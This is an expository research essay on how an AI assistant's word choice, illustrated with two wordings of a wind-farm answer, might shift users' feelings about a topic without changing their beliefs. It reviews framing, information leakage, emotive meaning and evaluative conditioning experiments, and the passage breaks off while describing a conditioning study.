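# Measuring how an AI assistant's style affects its users' feelings about topics

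## Background on feelings, beliefs and style

Two answers from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can make the same factual claims but differ in style, which includes tone, warmth, wording and imagery. That difference might change how readers feel about a topic without changing what they believe about it. To test this, researchers would have to measure feelings and beliefs separately in people who have read answers that differ only in style.

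### One question, two answers

Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow a wind farm on the nearby hills, and a resident asks an assistant whether it should. Here is one possible answer, with the words that matter in bold:

> If the town allows it, turbines would **rise** over the hills, about 170 metres to the blade tip. Their **hum** is typically under 40 decibels beyond 400 metres. Landowners **earn** rent for hosting them. The blades **kill** some birds, though house cats kill far more. When the wind **rests**, other power plants have to supply the electricity.

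And here is another:

> If the town allows it, turbines would **loom** over the hills, about 170 metres to the blade tip. Beyond 400 metres, their **drone** is typically under 40 decibels. Landowners **pocket** rent for hosting them. The blades **cut down** some birds, though house cats kill far more. When the wind **dies**, other power plants have to fill the gap.

Both answers contain the same five claims, about height, noise, rent, birds and backup power, and all five fit real wind farms. The height follows from figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Land-Based Wind Market Report 2024* (2024). The average turbine installed in the United States in 2023 had a hub height of 103.4 metres and a rotor diameter of 133.8 metres, so its blades reached about 170 metres. The other four claims come from the department's public question-and-answer page on wind energy, which describes the sound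 of the generator as a "hum".

*Style* means everything in an answer that can vary while its factual claims stay the same. Swapping "rise" for "loom" is a change of style, and so is opening with a friendly remark about the town. The choice of facts is not part of style. The first answer could have added an example from the Government of Western Australia's *Wind Farms in WA*, in which one wind farm's 51 turbines take up about 0.03% of the site and grazing and cropping continue around them. The second could have dropped the birds and mentioned the flickering shadow that turning blades can cast up to 1,400 metres away. Either change might well affect a reader's feelings, but by telling the reader something new.

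The line between feelings and beliefs is less clear than the definition suggests. "Drone" may lead some readers to expect a more tiresome noise than "hum" does, which is a change in belief. An author may intend two answers to convey the same facts, but that doesn't ensure that they do, so researchers need to check with readers.

### Attitudes, beliefs, feelings and moods

*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), a chapter of a standard handbook of social psychology, defines an attitude as "someone's general evaluation of a target entity", where the target can be a person, an object, an idea or a policy. The resident's attitude to wind farms is an overall evaluation of them as good or bad, and the resident may be for them, against them, indifferent or torn. The definition doesn't specify what the evaluation is based on. One resident may oppose the wind farm because she expects it to lower the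 value of her house, and another because the sight of turbines makes him uneasy, but a question about their overall opinion would record the same attitude for both.

A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, more or less firmly. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, treat it as a subjective probability that something has a given attribute. The resident might think it 80% likely that turbines 600 metres from her house would stay under 40 decibels. This belief could be right or wrong, and evidence could correct it. It doesn't determine her feelings, since she may be sure that the turbines would be quiet and still dislike them.

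*Topic feeling* is the liking, unease, disgust or other emotion that a person has towards a topic. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, proposes that every emotion is about something that matters to the person who has it. On this view, a reader who lives far from any hills and does not care about wind power has no emotion about the wind farm for an answer to change. An experiment that recruits mostly such people could find no effect and tell us little about the resident who has to live near it.

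Researchers can measure feelings and beliefs about a technology with separate questions. van Giesen, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation toward Familiar and Unfamiliar Attitude Objects*, asked 1,870 Dutch adults about products such as solar panels, batteries and medicines, some conventional and some using nanotechnology. One set of questions asked how strongly people felt emotions such as joy, fascination, fear and disgust while reading about each product. Another asked how far words such as "useful", "functional" and "harmful" applied to it. The answers fell into two groups after the researchers dropped two items that fitted poorly, "boredom" and "nice". People's overall attitudes to the unfamiliar nanotechnology products were more closely related to their feelings than to their thoughts. If this holds more widely, an assistant's style may matter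 most on subjects that users know little about, which are presumably subjects they often consult it on.

That second set of questions may also measure feelings, because "useful" and "harmful" are partly value judgments. A person who has come to dislike wind farms may rate them as less useful without having changed her mind about any fact. A cleaner test of belief would ask about specific facts, such as how loud the turbines are at 400 metres or whether they kill more birds than cats do.

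*Mood* is how a person feels at the moment, directed at nothing in particular. Psychologists disagree about how to distinguish it from emotion. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, separates the two mainly by duration and cause. Emotions are short and follow an identifiable event, while moods last longer and have no clear source. Ortony objects that some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours, and separates them by whether they are about anything. If the first answer leaves the resident cheerful for three minutes, but not about anything in particular, that looks like an emotion by Lane's criterion, since it was brief and had an obvious cause. Ortony's criterion makes it a mood, because a mood can have a known cause without being about that cause. Ortony's criterion is more useful for this subject, where the main question is whether the change in feeling is about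 wind farms.

*Valence* is how positive or negative something is, and it applies to words and images as well as to feelings. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) defines a word's valence as its pleasantness and provides a rating for each lemma, the dictionary form of a word. These ratings can be used to measure the difference in valence between two versions of a text. But they describe only the words, and a reader can see an unpleasant word in a sentence about turbines without feeling worse about turbines.

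### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

*Affective influence* refers only to a change in a user's feelings about a topic caused by the style of an answer. Two other effects can look much like it.

Imagine that three residents read the first answer and all report that it left them with a good feeling. Only Anna shows affective influence, because she now likes the idea of turbines on the hills more than she did. Ben is in a better mood, and would also have felt more positive about a new car park if the next question had been about one. Carla found the assistant pleasant and would use it again, but she feels the same about wind farms as before.

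A single question such as "How did that answer make you feel?" cannot distinguish between Anna's, Ben's and Carla's reactions. A survey could start with three questions: how the person feels about wind farms, how they feel right now, and how much they liked the assistant. A question about an unrelated topic would help to identify Ben, because his good mood should also affect that answer, while Anna's new liking should stay mostly with wind farms. The thumbs-up button in many chat products comes closest to measuring Carla's reaction, so a company could collect millions of those ratings and learn very little about how its assistant's style affects feelings about wind power.

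The three can also occur together, or one can lead to another. Ben's mood, while it lasts, may affect his view of the wind farm. This is a reason to measure all three in the same people.

### Terms for reading the experiments

*Random assignment* means that chance decides who reads which answer. In ordinary conversations, residents who already love wind farms may ask about them cheerfully and get cheerful answers back, so cheerful answers and positive feelings would go together even if style had no effect. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in almost every respect before they read anything. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, randomly divided 1,500 people into three groups. The groups' average attitudes beforehand were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and chance alone would produce gaps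 at least that large about 40% of the time.

A *control group* goes through the same procedure without the thing being tested. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how conversations with AI models affect people's views of policy proposals, the control group chatted with the model about travel. Half of the topics concerned AI chatbots, and merely talking to one could have changed what people thought of them. For the wind farm, the natural control is a third answer that gives the same five facts in the plainest words. Without it, researchers who found a four-point gap between the "rise" and "loom" answers could not tell whether the first had raised feelings or the second had lowered them.

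*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. If a study tests ten emotions, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and style affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, treating the tests as independent). Naming the main measure in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever emotion happened to show a difference.

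A *standardised effect size* expresses a difference between groups relative to how much people differ from one another anyway:

effect size = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores around the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, attitudes on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 25. If the readers of "rise" ended up 5 points more favourable than the readers of "loom", the standardised effect would be 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. With a bell-shaped spread of scores, the average reader of "rise" would then be more favourable than about 58% of the readers of "loom", compared with 50% if there were no effect. Standardising makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales. On the feelings scale of van Giesen and colleagues, which runs from 1 to 7 and has a standard deviation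 of 1.07, an effect of 0.2 is a shift of about a fifth of a point. The standardised effect also depends on who takes part. Among people whose views are more alike, with a standard deviation of 12.5, the same 5 points would be an effect of 0.4.

A *percentage-point effect* is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group and 45% of the other support the wind farm, the effect is 5 percentage points, although support is 12.5% higher in relative terms. Studies of AI persuasion often use the same unit for movement along a 0–100 scale of agreement. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments with effects such as 12 points on policy issues and 16.5 points on belief in conspiracy theories. In most of these experiments the AI system was trying to persuade people, usually with arguments and evidence, so the figures don't measure the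 effect of style alone.

Such results are also hard to carry over because studies of AI influence, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after they read an AI system's output or talk to it. Agreement with "the town should allow the wind farm" reflects an attitude, while agreement with "the turbines will be quiet at 400 metres" reflects a belief. Neither records a feeling, and a change in attitude could have come from feelings, beliefs or both.

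Researchers can use *explicit measures*, which involve asking people how they feel, or *implicit measures*, which involve inferring feelings from something else, such as the speed or errors of people's responses in a sorting task. Albarracín and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 126 studies that found a correlation of .24 between explicit measures and the best-known implicit one. At that correlation, one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. An experiment could therefore find an effect of style with one kind of measure and miss it with the other.

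### Why assistants are worth measuring

People have always met loaded words in newspapers and from their neighbours, but with assistants, many people put the same questions to the same few models. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly active users. If one in a thousand of them asked about wind power in a given week, that would be more than a million people. If the model's usual wording moved each person's view by one point out of 100 in the same direction, nobody would notice the change in themselves, but the group's average view would move by a point. If those people talked to a million different neighbours instead, the slants would go in both directions and many would cancel out.

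This is a reason to measure, but it isn't evidence that such a tilt exists. A model's wording varies from one answer to the next, so its slants may cancel out. The effect on a reader may also fade within minutes. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic evidence of AI influence outside the laboratory is limited, and that people who hear several competing views may be less open to any one of them.

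A small tilt would also be hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a one-point effect is an effect size of 0.04, and a simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 9,800 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. A 5-point effect would need about 390 in each.

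## What it means to change a feeling without changing a belief

To test the idea that style can change feelings without changing beliefs, researchers need to state it precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.

### The exact claim

Take two answers that make the same factual claims in different styles, and let chance decide who reads which. The claim has two parts:

1. The two groups of readers differ, on average, in how they feel about the topic.
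2. On each belief about the topic, the groups' averages differ by less than a margin that the researchers stated in advance.

The margin is necessary because two groups almost never give exactly the same average answer. For the wind farm, the claim would hold if readers of the "rise" answer liked the idea of the turbines 5 points more, on a 100-point scale, than readers of the "loom" answer, and the groups differed by less than 2 points on each belief about noise, height, rent, birds and backup power.

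Whether a 2-point margin is small enough depends on how strongly beliefs affect feelings. Suppose a one-point change in any of the five beliefs moves feelings by half a point, and these effects add up. If every belief shifted by 1.9 points in the favourable direction, feelings would rise by 5 × 1.9 × 0.5 = 4.75 points. Beliefs would then explain nearly all of the difference in feelings, even though each stayed within its margin. Researchers therefore need a limit on the combined effect of the beliefs as well as on each belief.

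Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If "drone" led half the readers to expect more noise and the other half to expect less, the group's average might not change. A questionnaire also can't cover everything a person believes about wind farms, so a change in feeling could come from a belief nobody asked about, such as an expectation that the neighbours will object. A study can rule out the likely candidates, but it is unreasonable to expect much more.

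If a resident dislikes the turbines only because the word "drone" made her expect more noise, style has changed her feelings by changing a belief. This doesn't count as affective influence, which requires style to change the feeling other than through a belief.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for the claim rests on three premises:

1. A person's attitude to a topic has an emotional basis that is partly separate from their beliefs.
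2. The style of an answer can affect that emotional basis.
3. Style can do so without telling the reader anything new about the topic.

If all three are true, an assistant's style can change users' feelings about a topic without changing their beliefs. That doesn't mean such changes are common or large.

People often have feelings that they know their beliefs don't support. Someone can be certain that a house spider is harmless and still leave the room. Examples like this make it hard to deny that feelings are at least partly separate from beliefs, which is all the premise requires. Survey results can be harder to interpret. In the Dutch survey by van Giesen and colleagues, questions about emotions and questions about usefulness formed two groups, but that doesn't prove that the answers had different causes. A resident's unease about turbines might be the sum of many small beliefs that no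 survey covers, including one based on a half-remembered story about a broken blade.

It is less obvious that style affects feelings about the topic than that it affects feelings about the words or the assistant. The most direct evidence that a feeling can carry over from one thing to another comes from research on evaluative conditioning, in which liking changes because two things appear together. Experiments on news stories offer some support too. Lecheler, Bos and Vliegenthart (2015), in *The mediating role of emotions*, surveyed 715 people and concluded that emotions are important in explaining why the framing of news affects opinions about immigration. But two framings of a news story usually differ in substance as well as style, so people may have been reacting emotionally to something they had just learned.

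The premise about new information is the easiest to challenge, because a reader can learn something from the writer's choice of words even when two answers contain the same facts. Four hard cases show why this matters.

### When one belief gets more weight

Imagine a resident who has two beliefs about the wind farm. She thinks that it will bring rent to local farmers, which she values at +40, and that it will kill some birds, which she values at −60. A simple model of her attitude is a weighted average:

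attitude = (weight of rent × 40) + (weight of birds × −60)

With equal weights of 0.5, her attitude is −10, so she is mildly opposed. If an answer makes rent seem like the main issue, and the weights become 0.7 for rent and 0.3 for birds, her attitude rises to +10. She now supports the wind farm, although her beliefs about rent and birds haven't changed.

Political scientists distinguish *belief content*, what a person takes to be true, from *belief importance*, how much each belief counts. *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) explains the distinction with an example about a new housing development, following Nelson and Oxley (1999). Persuasion convinces people that the development will be good or bad for the economy. Framing convinces them that the economy matters more than the environment in this case, whatever economic effect they expect.

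Early experiments suggested that framing works mainly by changing how important people think a consideration is. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people one of two local television reports about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The reports changed how important public order seemed to viewers, but not how readily the ideas of free speech and public order came to mind. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997) used a further experiment in a companion paper, *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, to argue that framing is more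 than persuasion as researchers had traditionally understood it.

Later studies also measured the content of people's beliefs and found that it changed too. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, gave Danish students one of two newspaper stories about a government plan to cut welfare benefits after six months. Both stories contained the same basic facts and a summary of each side's position. One was headlined "More people to be forced into jobs" and the other "New bill creates more poverty". Each quoted a different official on why people were on welfare. A control group read about international terrorism. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the plan was 0.55 after the jobs story, 0.36 after the poverty story and 0.44 in the control group.

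Readers of the jobs story rated work incentives as more important than readers of the poverty story did (0.78 against 0.70). But the two groups also differed in how far they thought people on welfare were to blame for not having a job, which is a difference in belief content. Among the students who knew most about politics, only importance helped explain the effect on support. Among those with moderate knowledge, both importance and belief content helped explain it. The least knowledgeable students showed no effect.

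*News framing and public opinion* (2012), an experiment with 1,537 people, also found both routes, with belief content the more prominent. Unlike in the Danish results, framing affected well-informed people more than others through both content and importance. Lecheler (2010) reports in *Framing politics* that people who cared about an issue personally responded more through importance, while people who cared less responded more through content. If assistants have similar effects, users who care little about a topic may be especially likely to pick up new beliefs from the slant of an answer. However, among the Canadian students whom Levine and Stephenson tested, framing alone did not significantly change either opinions about welfare or the importance of people's beliefs.

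These experiments give reason not to assume that a change of emphasis leaves beliefs unchanged, but they are weaker evidence about which route matters more. The researchers randomly assigned the stories the Danish students read, but not how important the students found work incentives. A student who had come to favour the plan for some other reason might have rated incentives as important to justify that view. In *Mediators of news framing effects*, Lecheler and de Vreese acknowledge a growing literature that criticises this kind of analysis when it relies on simple survey experiments.

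They also provide little evidence about feelings, since Slothuus measured support for a policy. The resident who gives more weight to rent may decide that the wind farm is a good idea and still feel uneasy when she pictures it. Her attitude has changed but her topic feeling hasn't. If she also warms to the turbines because of a change of style, it seems right to count this as affective influence, since she holds the same beliefs about what the wind farm will do. A strict critic could point out that "rent is the main issue" is also a belief, but it is a belief about what to care about, and no measurement of turbines, birds or bank accounts could prove it false.

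### When the wording is a hint

People may give a belief more weight because they take a speaker's emphasis as advice. Druckman tested this by attributing statements about government spending on the poor to either the retired general Colin Powell or the talk-show host Jerry Springer. In a pretest, people had rated Powell the most credible of seven possible sources and Springer the least. From this and a second experiment, Druckman concluded that a lack of credibility limits a speaker's power to frame an issue. This fits well with the idea that readers take emphasis as advice, because the source should matter less if they simply absorbed a text's slant.

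Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue more generally that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can be evidence about something neither description states. They call this *information leakage*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, as with a glass that is half full and half empty. But people are more likely to call the glass half empty if it was full earlier, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to think it used to be full.

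The same reasoning applies to "rise" and "loom". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the writer knows of a serious problem with the wind farm. She also assumes that writers who know of a problem choose "loom" 60% of the time, and that other writers choose it 20% of the time. If she reads "loom", Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

If she reads "rise" instead, the probability falls to about 18%. The numbers are invented to illustrate how two answers with the same five facts could leave reasonable readers with very different beliefs.

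This bears on an older debate about whether framing effects are irrational. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, treats the choice between "95% employment" and "5% unemployment" as arbitrary because the speaker is free to use either. On Sher and McKenzie's view, the choice can be informative because the speaker has that freedom.

When an AI model writes "loom", the word may be only weak evidence of a problem with the turbines, since it could reflect the model's training texts, the phrasing of the user's question or chance. A reader may still infer that there is a hidden problem. If she dislikes the turbines more because of that suspicion, the wording has changed her feeling by changing a belief, even if the belief is mistaken, so the change doesn't count as affective influence.

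Researchers could try to remove the hint by telling half of the participants, truthfully, that a coin toss had decided which of two wordings of the same facts they read. These readers would have no good reason to treat "loom" as a clue about the wind farm. If the difference in feelings between the two wordings were just as large among them as among the other participants, leakage would be a poor explanation, provided they had understood and believed the notice.

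### Meaning that is not a claim

Several philosophers of language have argued that words also have a kind of meaning that isn't true or false. If they are right, leakage doesn't necessarily turn every effect of style into an effect of information.

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Charles Stevenson described emotive meaning as a word's tendency, built up through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people. He called it the "immediate aura of feeling which hovers about a word". If "loom" has such an aura, it could make a reader uneasy even if she draws no conclusion about the turbines or the writer. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson separated emotive meaning that is independent of a word's descriptive meaning from emotive meaning that depends on the description, or on what the word suggests. "Drone" may be an example of the dependent kind, unpleasant mostly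 because it suggests a monotonous noise. Only the independent kind clearly supports the claim about style.

Elisabeth Camp's *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (2019) describes a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice some things rather than others, to explain them in certain ways and to respond to them. Two residents could accept the same facts about the wind farm, yet one could see it mainly as a source of income and the other as an intrusion on the hills. An answer could move a reader from one perspective to the other without adding any facts. This looks a lot like a change in belief importance, but it also includes feelings and habits of attention.

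David Beaver and Jason Stanley's *The Politics of Language* (2023) makes it harder to separate information from feeling. They use *resonance* for the connection between a word and whatever tends to accompany its use, which can include emotions and social practices as well as facts. "Loom" might resonate with dread because people use it in frightening contexts. Those contexts could also lead a reader to expect something bad, so the same history of use could produce both the dread and the expectation. Beaver and Stanley also reject the idea of perfectly neutral language. If they are right, a control answer in the plainest possible words is a useful comparison but still has some emotional colouring.

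All three accounts explain how an assistant's style could affect users' feelings without the assistant making a claim. They don't show that this happens in a given case, and researchers would have to test whether users' beliefs had changed too.

### When the new belief is an evaluation

Suppose a resident reads the "loom" answer and comes away thinking "wind farms are ugly". If this is a new belief, her beliefs have changed along with her feelings. But the thought may do little more than express her new dislike.

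The answer depends partly on what evaluative words mean. Stevenson held that moral judgments mainly express and influence attitudes, and one could treat "ugly" the same way. Questionnaire items about dislike and ugliness would then measure much the same reaction. But someone who thinks things really are beautiful or ugly would say the resident has formed a belief, which could be mistaken.

An experiment doesn't have to settle whether calling wind turbines ugly expresses a belief or a feeling if it limits its claim to factual beliefs. If people's judgments of ugliness change along with their feelings about the turbines, and their factual beliefs stay within the margin, the result counts as affective influence in this restricted sense. Words that mix fact and evaluation need more care. "Intrusive" can mean that the turbines are visible from many places, or that the speaker hates seeing them.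 Researchers would do better to ask separately how much of the town can see the turbines and how people feel about the view.

### When the feeling comes first

Beliefs may also change after feelings do. A resident who becomes uneasy about turbines on Monday might spend the week reading about noise complaints and, by Friday, expect the turbines to be louder than she did before. If researchers measured her beliefs only on Friday, they could conclude that the answer influenced her feelings by giving her information, when the feeling came first.

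A change in feeling that later leads to a change in belief counts as affective influence. To recognise it, researchers would have to measure feelings and beliefs soon after reading and again later. Lecheler measured an effect of news framing on opinions after one day, one week and two weeks and found it surprisingly durable, which suggests that longer follow-ups are worthwhile.

Even then, the order can be hard to establish. Lecheler and de Vreese describe a study by Feinholdt in which an unfamiliar news frame seemed to cause surprise, then anger, and then a change in how people intended to act. They caution that researchers have to make large assumptions to put such steps in order when an experiment takes place in a single session. A feeling could also affect beliefs within minutes, perhaps while people were still filling in the questionnaire.

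Beliefs may not change when feelings do. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) found in survey experiments that changing one political attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose views normally go together. Their experiments concerned attitudes rather than feelings and factual beliefs, but they make it reasonable to expect that some changes in feeling will leave beliefs unchanged.

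### Which cases count

| What happens to the reader | Wind farm example | Affective influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Style changes the weight of a belief, and feelings change too | She believes the same things about rent and birds, but rent now matters more and she likes the turbines more | Yes, if no belief about the facts changed first |
| Style changes the weight of a belief, and feelings stay the same | She now supports the wind farm but is as uneasy as before | No, this is a change in attitude only |
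| The wording works as a hint | She takes "loom" as a sign of a hidden problem and dislikes the turbines as a result | No, a new belief caused the feeling |
| The new belief is an evaluation | She now thinks that wind farms are ugly | Yes, if she also feels worse about them and her factual beliefs stay within the margin |
| The feeling changes first and beliefs follow | She becomes uneasy, reads about noise complaints and later expects more noise | Yes for the first change in feeling; the new belief is a consequence |

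## Evaluative conditioning, or liking that comes from pairing

If the word "loom" makes a reader uneasy about turbines without telling her anything about them, her unease has transferred from the word to the turbines. Psychologists have studied similar transfers in the laboratory since the 1930s. They call the effect *evaluative conditioning* when people come to like something more or less because it appeared together with something they already liked or disliked. The term refers only to the effect, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

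### A standard experiment

Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, used a procedure that is typical of the field:

1. They chose items that people feel neutral about, in this case eight grey drawings of cars.
2. They chose items that people already like or dislike, in this case pleasant and unpleasant sounds.
3. They paired the two. For each participant, chance decided which cars came with pleasant sounds and which with unpleasant ones. Each car appeared with its kind of sound ten times.
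4. They asked participants to rate each car on a slider from −100 to 100, and to choose which of two cars they would want to buy.

The effect is the difference in liking between cars paired with pleasant sounds and cars paired with unpleasant ones. The sounds were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from some cars looking nicer. Each participant also heard both kinds of sound, which separates feelings about a particular car from general mood, because a good or bad mood should affect all the ratings and leave the difference much the same.

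In all three of their experiments, participants came to prefer the cars paired with pleasant sounds, as long as each car stayed on the screen for a full second. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, or 13 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The effects varied much more than chance would explain. They were larger when people were aware of the pairings, when the liked or disliked item was visible long enough to see, and when researchers asked people directly how they felt instead of using an implicit measure. The 13-point figure is a poor forecast of what a change of wording would do, because sitting through dozens of pairings is very different from reading one answer.

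### Names paired with words

In *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, Staats and Staats (1958) used words for both halves of each pair, so their procedure is closer to text. They told students that the study was about learning two sets of words at once. Six nationality names, including "Dutch" and "Swedish", appeared on a screen for five seconds at a time. About a second after each name appeared, the experimenter said a word and the students repeated it aloud. Each name appeared 18 times, each time with a different word.

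One group heard pleasant words such as "gift", "sacred" and "happy" with "Dutch", and unpleasant words such as "bitter", "ugly" and "failure" with "Swedish". The other group heard the reverse. The other four names came with words like "chair" and "twelve". A second experiment did the same with men's first names. The students then rated each name from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant), with these average results:

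| Name | After pleasant words | After unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Swedish | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| Tom | 2.71 | 3.42 |
| Bill | 1.79 | 4.12 |

Names that had been paired with pleasant words were rated more favorably, by about 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.5 points in the second. For nationalities, the whole difference came from "Swedish", while "Dutch" got the same average rating either way. Each of those averages came from only 12 students, so this unevenness may be due to chance.

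Staats and Staats excluded 17 students who had noticed a connection between a name and the kind of word that followed it. They concluded that the others had changed their attitudes without being aware of the pairings. Page (1969) questioned participants more closely and found the effect only in people who had worked out what the researchers expected to find, according to Olson and Fazio's *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning* (2001). Those people may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Later researchers reduced this problem by having a different experimenter collect the ratings in what looked like an unrelated study.

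Staats and Staats thought that ordinary sentences work in the same way. In their example, "Dutch people are honest" attaches the good feeling that "honest" evokes to "Dutch". But that sentence also gives anyone who believes it a reason to like Dutch people, which hearing "gift" after "Dutch" does not. Their experiment is therefore a better model of loaded words that appear near a topic without describing it. For example, an answer about turbines might mention that the wind sometimes "dies", a grim word that describes the wind rather than the turbines.

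### Two explanations

Early researchers mostly explained the effect by association, meaning that two things a person repeatedly encounters together become linked in memory and the feeling about one spreads to the other. *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) keeps this idea but adds another kind of learning. In its model, *associative learning* links things that occur together, however they are related and whether or not the person believes what she has read about them. *Propositional learning* records how the things are related and depends on whether the person thinks the relation is real.

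In their example, someone who keeps reading about aspirin and headaches together may form a link between the two, which could make aspirin feel slightly unpleasant. The same person also learns that aspirin relieves headaches, which is a reason to like it. According to the model, researchers can tell these two kinds of learning apart by their different effects on spontaneous reactions and considered judgments. The link would show up most clearly in a quick reaction, such as a response in a timed sorting task.

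The model allows for links to a feeling as well as to a particular item. A name that always comes with the same word may bring that word to mind, while a name that comes with many different pleasant words, as in the experiments by Staats and Staats, may become linked to the pleasant feeling itself. The link to the feeling should last even if the person later stops liking the words. If an assistant's answers create links at all, they would probably be links to feelings, because a topic rarely appears with the same loaded word every time.

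Jan De Houwer and others argue that propositional learning is enough to explain the effect. On their account, people notice that two things occur together, form a thought such as "this car comes with a horrible noise", and then judge whether it is true and what it implies about the car. If they form no such thought, their liking doesn't change. This account is simpler because it involves only one kind of learning, and it makes the risky prediction that people who don't notice the pairings will show no effect.

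The evidence may favour different explanations in different cases. *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning* (De Houwer, 2007) suggests that the conditions for evaluative conditioning depend on the process that produces it in each case, which could explain why experiments so often conflict.

### When people know how the items are related

One way to test the explanations is to keep the pairings the same and change what people think they mean. In *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events*, Hughes, Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and Unkelbach in which unknown, neutral faces appeared next to likeable or unlikeable ones. When participants thought of the two people in each pair as friends, they came to like the neutral faces shown with likeable ones and dislike those shown with unlikeable ones. When participants thought of the two as enemies, the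 effect shrank or reversed.

A simple association between two faces can't explain this, because the faces appeared together in both cases. The propositional account explains it easily, since being a likeable person's enemy suggests something bad about someone. The associative-propositional model can explain it too, because it includes propositional learning. To tell the two theories apart, researchers need to look at quick reactions, where associative learning should have more influence.

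Hughes and colleagues used relations that differed in strength instead of opposite relations. They showed 180 online volunteers photographs of two men, one always next to positive words such as "kind" and the other always next to negative words such as "nasty". Each man appeared 30 times. One group learned that the men had chosen the words and so caused them to appear. Another learned that the experimenters had chosen the words and that each man merely predicted which kind would appear. A third learned that the men had nothing to do with the words.

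Participants rated the men from −5 to +5. They also took the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words with two keys. Researchers infer that people like a man if they sort faster when his face shares a key with good words than with bad words.

| What participants learned | Gap between the two men's ratings | Effect size, ratings | Effect size, sorting task |
|---|---|---|---|
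| The men caused the words | 5.3 points | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| The men predicted the words | 4.1 points | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| The men were unrelated to the words | 2.5 points | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The stated relation affected both measures. Hughes and colleagues see this as evidence against theories in which quick reactions mainly follow the pairings, especially after as many as 30. Supporters of the associative-propositional model can reply that the model allows considered thoughts to influence quick reactions indirectly, by changing which associations are active. The evidence that "caused" affected ratings more than "predicted" was weak, and the sorting task showed no reliable difference between "predicted" and "unrelated".

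The most interesting result for a study of style is that telling participants the men were unrelated to the words cut the gap in ratings by about half but didn't remove it. This is like telling readers that a coin toss decided the wording of an answer. Either theory can explain the remaining gap. A link may form regardless of what people are told, or people may still think "this man keeps appearing with nasty words" and give that more weight than the notice. The gap was smaller among participants who said they believed the notice more (correlation −0.37), so part of the remaining effect may have come from people who doubted it.

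### Whether the effect depends on a belief

The dispute over the cause matters for the claim that style can change feelings but not beliefs. A mere association in memory could change how a reader feels about turbines without giving her a new belief. On the propositional account, she first has to form a thought, perhaps "turbines keep turning up beside grim words". That thought is a new and true belief, so the effect would involve belief in some sense.

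But it is a belief about the answer, so the resident could hold it and still give the same replies as before to questions about noise, rent, birds, height and backup power. Whether her dislike of the turbines counts as affective influence depends on how she gets to it from that belief. If she reasons that a writer who chooses grim words must know of a problem, the wording has worked as a hint, and her dislike doesn't count. She might instead think something vaguer, such as "this goes with bad things, so it's probably bad". That is an evaluation, like "wind farms are ugly", so her dislike would still count if her factual beliefs stayed within the margin.

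Researchers can't tell these routes apart from ratings of the turbines alone. They would also have to ask readers what they noticed about the wording and what they concluded from it. They should ask these questions last, because the questions could lead readers to notice the wording or guess what the study is about.

### The surveillance task

Olson and Fazio tested whether attitudes can change when people don't notice the pairings. They told 45 women students that the experiment was about video surveillance. Words and pictures appeared on a screen in five blocks of 86 displays, with each display lasting a second and a half. To give the students something else to look for, Olson and Fazio had them press a key whenever a particular Pokémon, a cartoon creature, appeared.

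Most of the other displays were blank or contained neutral items, such as an umbrella. But two Pokémon that the students were not looking for appeared 20 times each, one with something pleasant, such as puppies or the word "excellent", and the other with something unpleasant, such as a cockroach or the word "terrible". Both characters were unfamiliar, so few students would have had feelings about them beforehand.

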